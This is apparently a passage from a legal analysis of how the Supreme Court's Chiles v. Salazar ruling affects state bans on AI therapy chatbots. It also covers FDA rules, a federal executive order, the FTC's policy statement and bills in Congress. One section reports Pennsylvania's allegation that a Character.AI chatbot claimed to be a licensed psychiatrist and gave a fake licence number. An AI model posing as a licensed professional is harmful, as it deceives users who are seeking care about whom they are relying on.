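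States have more freedom to restrict speech when it is closely tied to a separate unlawful act, such as selling contraband, or when the rule has nothing to do with the message. For example, a ban on outdoor fires may stop someone from burning a flag in protest. Colorado's law fitted neither exception. The state conceded that life coaches and other unlicensed people could lawfully give the advice the law forbade Chiles to give.

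The law also favoured one opinion. A counsellor could help a gay teenager accept his orientation but could not help one who wanted to change it. The Court calls this viewpoint discrimination and regards it as the worst kind of restriction on speech. Such a law must normally pass strict scrutiny, which few laws do. The state has to prove that its rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The Court sent the case back to the lower courts to apply a sufficiently demanding test.

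Colorado also cited the long history of medical licensing. Gorsuch answered that licensing laws have traditionally set the qualifications for entering a profession, not the opinions its members may express. States that reserve therapy for licensed people will rely on that distinction. But he also observed that the first state bill to license counsellors apparently dates only from 1976. That works against these states, because the Court wants evidence of a long tradition before it gives any category of speech less protection.

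Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, agreed with the result but wrote separately about laws that single out a subject without favouring an opinion on it. She thought such laws did not need strict scrutiny where there was no "realistic possibility that official suppression of ideas is afoot", and suggested that many rules on what doctors and counsellors say to patients might meet that condition. The Court left that question for another case.

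Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented. In her view, a state that bans a harmful treatment restricts the therapist's words only incidentally, and it should not matter whether the harm comes from speech or a scalpel. She argued that standards of care always favor some views over others, and that no one objects when a state stops a dietician from telling a patient with anorexia to eat less. She feared that therapists could now claim a constitutional right to give bad care. The American Psychological Association also worried about the ruling's effect on the regulation of therapy (Vile, 2026, *Chiles v. Salazar (2026)*).

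Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson would probably be receptive to a viewpoint-neutral therapy law. A state would still need two more votes for a majority, and none of the other six justices joined Kagan's opinion.

### Whose speech a chatbot's reply is

Unlike Chiles, a chatbot has no rights of its own, so the First Amendment can protect its reply only if the reply involves the rights of the company that made the chatbot or the user who reads the reply.

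A company can argue that it decided how its chatbot would speak. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has made this argument in a suit against Colorado, calling its staff's choices in developing a model "speech-based editorial decisions". The argument is fairly persuasive for a therapy app whose psychologists wrote the instructions and example conversations. It is weaker for a reply that nobody at the company foresaw or would have approved. It is also risky in Nevada, because evidence that a company shaped its chatbot's therapeutic replies helps prove that it "specifically programmed" the system to provide care, which the state forbids.

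Users have rights too, because the First Amendment protects receiving information as well as giving it. In 1965 the Supreme Court ruled that Americans had the right to receive communist propaganda by post from abroad without having to request it, and the justices did not need to decide whether the foreign senders had any rights. FIRE, a free speech organisation, argues that the First Amendment protects both developers and users of chatbots, and that typing a prompt is communication. The therapy laws do not punish anyone for typing, but a woman cannot discuss her panic attacks with an app built for that purpose if the state has driven the app out.

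In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida considered whether a chatbot's output is speech, in Megan Garcia's suit against Character.AI over her son's death. The judge was not prepared, at that early stage, to hold that it is, but she let the company rely on its users' right to receive it. The ruling does not bind other courts. Judges will probably eventually give chatbot text some protection, since it is hard to explain why readers should lose their rights because software wrote the text. Any of the seven states could still argue the opposite if its law is challenged.

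### Testing a ban on offering therapy

Slingshot AI withdrew its therapy app, Ash, from Illinois in 2025. Suppose it now sued to return.

Slingshot could probably sue without breaking the law first. Chiles sued before Colorado took any action against her, and the Court let her proceed because she faced a credible threat of enforcement and the state would not rule it out. Illinois has announced it will fine every confirmed violation.

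The court would then ask whether the ban regulates speech. Ash only converses, so after Chiles the state cannot win simply by calling the conversation a treatment. Illinois would say that it regulates the business of offering therapy, not any particular sentence. A federal appeals court accepted a similar argument in *Del Castillo v. Secretary* in 2022, when it upheld Florida's licence requirement for paid, individual dietary advice. That reasoning looks weaker now because it treated advice as conduct. In *Serafine v. Branaman* in 2016, another appeals court struck down part of Texas's definition of practising psychology because it was broad enough to cover life coaches and support groups. The Illinois definition is similarly broad, since it refers to any service that will "improve" mental health. Neither decision binds the courts in Illinois.

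If the ban regulates speech, it does so by subject, since Ash could discuss cooking without a licensed professional. But the law does not seem to favour any viewpoint, because it applies whether Ash tells users to accept their anxiety or to fight it. Slingshot could argue that the state prefers human speakers to software, but that preference does not favour a viewpoint.

Its best argument on this point rests on the exemption for religious counselling. Illinois lets a priest tell a grieving man to pray but bars a secular app from offering him therapy, and the Supreme Court has treated religious perspectives as viewpoints in earlier cases. Illinois would reply, probably successfully, that the exemption only keeps the state out of church affairs. Vermont would not need that defence, because its legislators removed the equivalent exemption.

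A ban on offering therapy most likely falls into the category that Kagan left open, laws that depend on subject but not on opinion. Under the majority's general rule, such laws also face strict scrutiny, and Illinois would probably lose under that test. Preventing suicide is a compelling interest, but Utah, California and New York pursue it with disclosure and crisis rules that leave the products on sale. The Illinois act also leaves general-purpose chatbots mostly unrestricted, although some of the worst reported cases involved them. And the state would have to defend a complete ban with evidence that better supports safety standards.

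Illinois has a good argument that the court should never get that far. A person without a licence may not open a practice to treat depression, even if she treats it only by talking. If the Ash app has a constitutional right to treat patients, she would seem to have one too. Few judges will want to accept Slingshot's claim, because doing so could undo the licensing of human therapists, which even the Chiles majority described as a matter of qualifications.

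Slingshot would answer that a licensing law lets people qualify. The unlicensed woman can study and pass an examination, but Ash cannot qualify however well it performs in trials, so for software the licence requirement is a ban. Illinois could correctly say that Slingshot is free to hire therapists, but Slingshot would then be selling a different product. Chiles gives support to both sides. The state has the better case if the court treats the ban as licensing, and Slingshot does if the court treats it as a rule about what an app may discuss.

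Maine, Vermont and Rhode Island exempt research and at least some federally authorised products, so they can more easily argue that their bans are tailored. Nevada is in a weaker position than Illinois because its rule for AI providers doesn't let a company comply by putting a licensed professional in charge. This makes the rule less like licensing and more like a ban on one kind of conversation.

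Therapists could bring their own cases. Like Chiles, an Illinois psychologist who may not let a chatbot reassure her clients is a licensed professional whose talk therapy the state restricts. But her claim is considerably weaker because the law restricts her use of a tool, and she may still say everything the chatbot would have said.

### Bans on claims and the law of advertising

Tennessee's law is much safer from a free speech challenge, because false advertising has little constitutional protection. Under *Central Hudson*, a 1980 decision, a state may ban advertisements that are misleading or promote something illegal. To restrict any other advertisement, the state must show that its rule directly advances a substantial interest and restricts no more speech than necessary, a test that is easier to satisfy than strict scrutiny. *Chiles* did not change these rules, and Gorsuch listed fraud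 among the traditional exceptions.

A company that advertises its chatbot as a licensed psychologist therefore has almost no First Amendment defence. Claims that may be true are harder cases. Tennessee also forbids saying that AI "is able to act as" a mental health professional. That claim would mislead people at present, but if good trials one day showed that a chatbot could do a counsellor's work, a company could argue that the state was suppressing a fact. A company could make the same argument against Colorado's ban on claims of equivalence. Both states might then have to require a disclaimer instead of banning the claim.

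A chatbot's statements to users are not always advertising. In 2012 the Supreme Court ruled that a man could not be convicted merely for lying about winning the Medal of Honor, because speech does not lose protection just because it is false. The justices distinguished his lie from lies told to obtain money or other advantages. A chatbot that claims to be licensed in order to keep a paying subscriber talking is close to fraud, while a character that plays a psychiatrist in a detective story the user asked for is closer to fiction.

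Pennsylvania's case against Character.AI tests these limits. In Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Shapiro Administration Sues Character.AI*, the governor's office alleges that a chatbot presented itself as a licensed psychiatrist and gave a fake Pennsylvania licence number. An Associated Press report in Newsday says the state wants the court to stop the company "from engaging in the unlawful practice of medicine and surgery". The state has a strong case on the fake licence number, but its claim that the chatbot practised medicine is more open to a challenge based on Chiles, because the chatbot only produced words.

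Disclosure requirements are also fairly safe. The Court usually applies a lenient test when a state makes a business disclose uncontroversial facts, and the fact that a user is talking to AI is hardly controversial. If a court struck down a ban on offering AI therapy, the state could still require that notice.

### How litigants have used the ruling

Before the Court ruled in Chiles, Paul Sherman, a lawyer at the libertarian Institute for Justice, suggested that the case might show how to challenge the Illinois rule on therapeutic communication, according to AEI's *Illinois Bans AI Therapy*.

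So far the ruling has turned up in other disputes. Graves, Weinstein and Hedlin (2026), in *How Litigants Are Testing Conversion Therapy Ruling's Scope*, described three in July 2026:

| Challenger | Law | Free speech argument | Position in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealPage, which makes rent-setting software | New York's ban on software that coordinates rents | Price recommendations are advice, and the law disfavours "profit-oriented speech" | Request to block the law pending |
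| xAI | Colorado's law on discrimination by AI systems | The law covers some subjects only, and allows unequal treatment that increases diversity | On hold; Colorado had repealed the disputed provisions |
| Shasta County | California's limits on what public employers say about unions | The law restricts only speech against joining | Pending in a state appeals court |

RealPage's suit is the most useful comparison. New York argued that recommending rents is part of an unlawful conspiracy to fix prices, which would bring it within one of the exceptions Gorsuch described. States with therapy bans would find it hard to make a similar argument, because the only unlawful act in offering Ash is the unlicensed therapy, which is itself speech.

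Colorado repealed its AI discrimination law, which is separate from its therapy act, in May, so xAI's case may never produce a ruling. Other companies can still use the suit as a model.

Lawyers disagree about how far Chiles reaches. Bloomberg Law's *Chiles Alters Trajectory for Professional Speech Cases* (2026) expected it to weaken states' defence of medical regulations well beyond conversion therapy. CIR, a public interest law firm, said the ruling had closed a loophole that governments had exploited for years, though CIR has a stake in that reading because it has a related case in Louisiana. Graves and colleagues thought courts might still limit the ruling to the facts of the case, and the Court itself called the question before it narrow.

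The ruling did not deter legislators. Tennessee's governor signed the ban on claims one day later, and Maine, Vermont and Rhode Island enacted bans on offering therapy in the three months after the ruling. Nobody has sued, perhaps simply because of the cost. Large AI companies have little to gain from challenging laws that mostly do not cover them, and the small companies that would gain can reword their websites for much less than a constitutional case would cost.

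### When the FDA regulates a therapy chatbot

Whether a therapy chatbot is a medical device depends mainly on its intended use, as it does for other digital therapeutics, and the maker's own claims are the best evidence of intent. Software counts as a device if it is intended to diagnose, treat, mitigate or prevent a condition. The FDA chooses not to enforce the device rules for some low-risk software, which can include even an app for people with diagnosed depression if it only shows them a coping skill each day. A general-purpose chatbot usually falls outside the device rules because its maker does not offer it as a treatment.

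On 6 November 2025 the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, met to discuss mental health devices that use generative AI. The FDA had not authorised any by then. It asked the panel to consider a hypothetical chatbot that a doctor prescribes to adults with major depression and that talks to them much as a therapist would. The panel then considered riskier versions, including one sold without a prescription and one for younger patients. It discussed what evidence a maker should provide, how to handle users who become suicidal, and how to monitor a model whose replies vary and whose developer keeps changing it. The committee only advises, so the meeting created no rules.

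In December 2025 the FDA announced TEMPO, a pilot programme in which it may let selected companies supply digital health devices to Medicare patients before it authorises the devices, while the companies collect data on the results. The pilot covers behavioural health, among other areas. In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on low-risk wellness products. Neither step set a safety standard for therapy chatbots. But TEMPO could matter in Maine, which exempts certain treatments that federal health programmes authorise or reimburse. A product in the pilot might qualify for that exemption without having passed a full FDA review.

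FDA authorisation probably does not let a company ignore a state ban. Congress has barred states from imposing safety requirements on a device that are "different from, or in addition to" federal ones. But the Supreme Court has mostly applied that clause to devices that passed the FDA's most demanding review, and therapy apps have generally used quicker routes. Under an FDA regulation, the clause also does not override state licensing of the healing professions. Illinois would rely on that regulation, but it would help Nevada less because Nevada's rule for companies is not a licensing rule.

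A company could argue instead that a state undermines federal policy when it bans what the FDA has judged safe and effective. A federal judge accepted that argument in 2014 and blocked a Massachusetts ban on an opioid painkiller. In 2025 a federal appeals court rejected a similar one about West Virginia's restrictions on an abortion drug. Rhode Island and Vermont avoid most of this conflict with their exemptions, while Colorado's exemption is narrower.

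### The executive order against state AI laws

On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which told federal officials to resist state AI laws. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states, and it directed the Commerce Department to identify objectionable laws, especially those that make models alter truthful outputs. States could also lose access to some federal money, including broadband funds, according to AGORA's *Executive Order on Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, a summary in a database of AI policy documents.

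The order also told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, to explain within 90 days how that law might override state AI laws, according to Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*. And it asked for a proposed federal statute that would override conflicting state laws.

That last request shows the limit of the order. The Constitution makes federal laws supreme over state laws, but Congress makes the federal laws. A president can direct federal agencies, but they can override state law only within powers Congress has given them. If Illinois fined a company for offering AI therapy, the company could not defend itself by citing the order. It would need to cite a federal statute, a valid federal regulation or the Constitution.

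The Justice Department needs the same kind of legal basis when it sues. One theory in the order is that state AI laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, but that theory is unlikely to defeat the therapy laws. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law on how farmers must house pigs whose meat is sold there, although nearly all the farmers were in other states. Like that law, the therapy laws apply equally to local and out-of-state companies.

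Supporting a company's own lawsuit may be more effective. Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, reported in August that the Justice Department had backed xAI's challenge to a Minnesota law against AI tools that create fake nude images. The department could do the same for a chatbot company that sued Illinois. The federal government had already sided with Chiles before the Supreme Court, arguing that a law restricting pure talk therapy does not regulate conduct.

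Federal pressure has also had some effect without a ruling. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026) describes how Colorado officials and interest groups renegotiated the state's AI discrimination law while facing the order and a federal lawsuit. The drafters of Colorado's therapy act, which was written the same spring, would have known about this, though nothing shows that it influenced them.

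In November 2026 the Justice Department created another task force. *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026) reported that the task force would coordinate criminal and civil enforcement involving AI. Its stated target is people who misuse AI, which could in principle include a company that passes off a chatbot as a doctor.

### The FTC's theory and the therapy laws

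The FTC published its proposed policy statement on 1 July 2026, well after the 90 days had passed. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* explains the theory that, because consumers expect accurate answers from AI, a company that secretly steers its system away from accuracy may be deceiving them, even if it does so to obey a state law. Since federal law forbids deception, it would override the conflicting state law.

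Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) says the FTC is concerned with objectives a company does not disclose, such as an ideological agenda. If so, a company could apparently avoid the problem by telling users what it has done. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, urged the agency to withdraw the statement, arguing that obeying a consumer protection law is not deceptive and that the FTC has no authority to preempt state laws. The second objection is strong because a policy statement sets out how an agency intends to use its powers and does not have the force of a regulation.

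The theory barely applies to the therapy laws in any case. A company can comply with the Illinois ban without deceiving anyone, by not offering its app. Tennessee's law makes companies more honest, and the FTC could itself act against a chatbot that falsely claimed to be a therapist. Colorado's law comes closest to a conflict. If a user asked a chatbot how it compared with a human therapist, and sound research showed that it did equally well, the law might stop the company from letting it say so.

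### Bills in Congress

Congress could pass a law overriding all seven state laws, but it has been reluctant to. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year freeze on state AI regulation from a budget bill. As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed any law overriding state AI laws.

In June 2026, two House members, one from each party, proposed a narrower bill. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that it would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". In return, large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks.

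Most of the therapy laws would probably survive that wording. Illinois, Maine, Vermont and Rhode Island regulate offering a service, and Colorado regulates therapists and advertising. Tennessee's law applies to anyone who "develops or deploys" AI, but it restricts only what they tell the public. Nevada's law would be the most vulnerable, because its rule depends on how a company programmed its system. Even so, the state could point out that the law forbids making the system available to people in Nevada, not building it, and that most therapy apps run on a model developed by another company.
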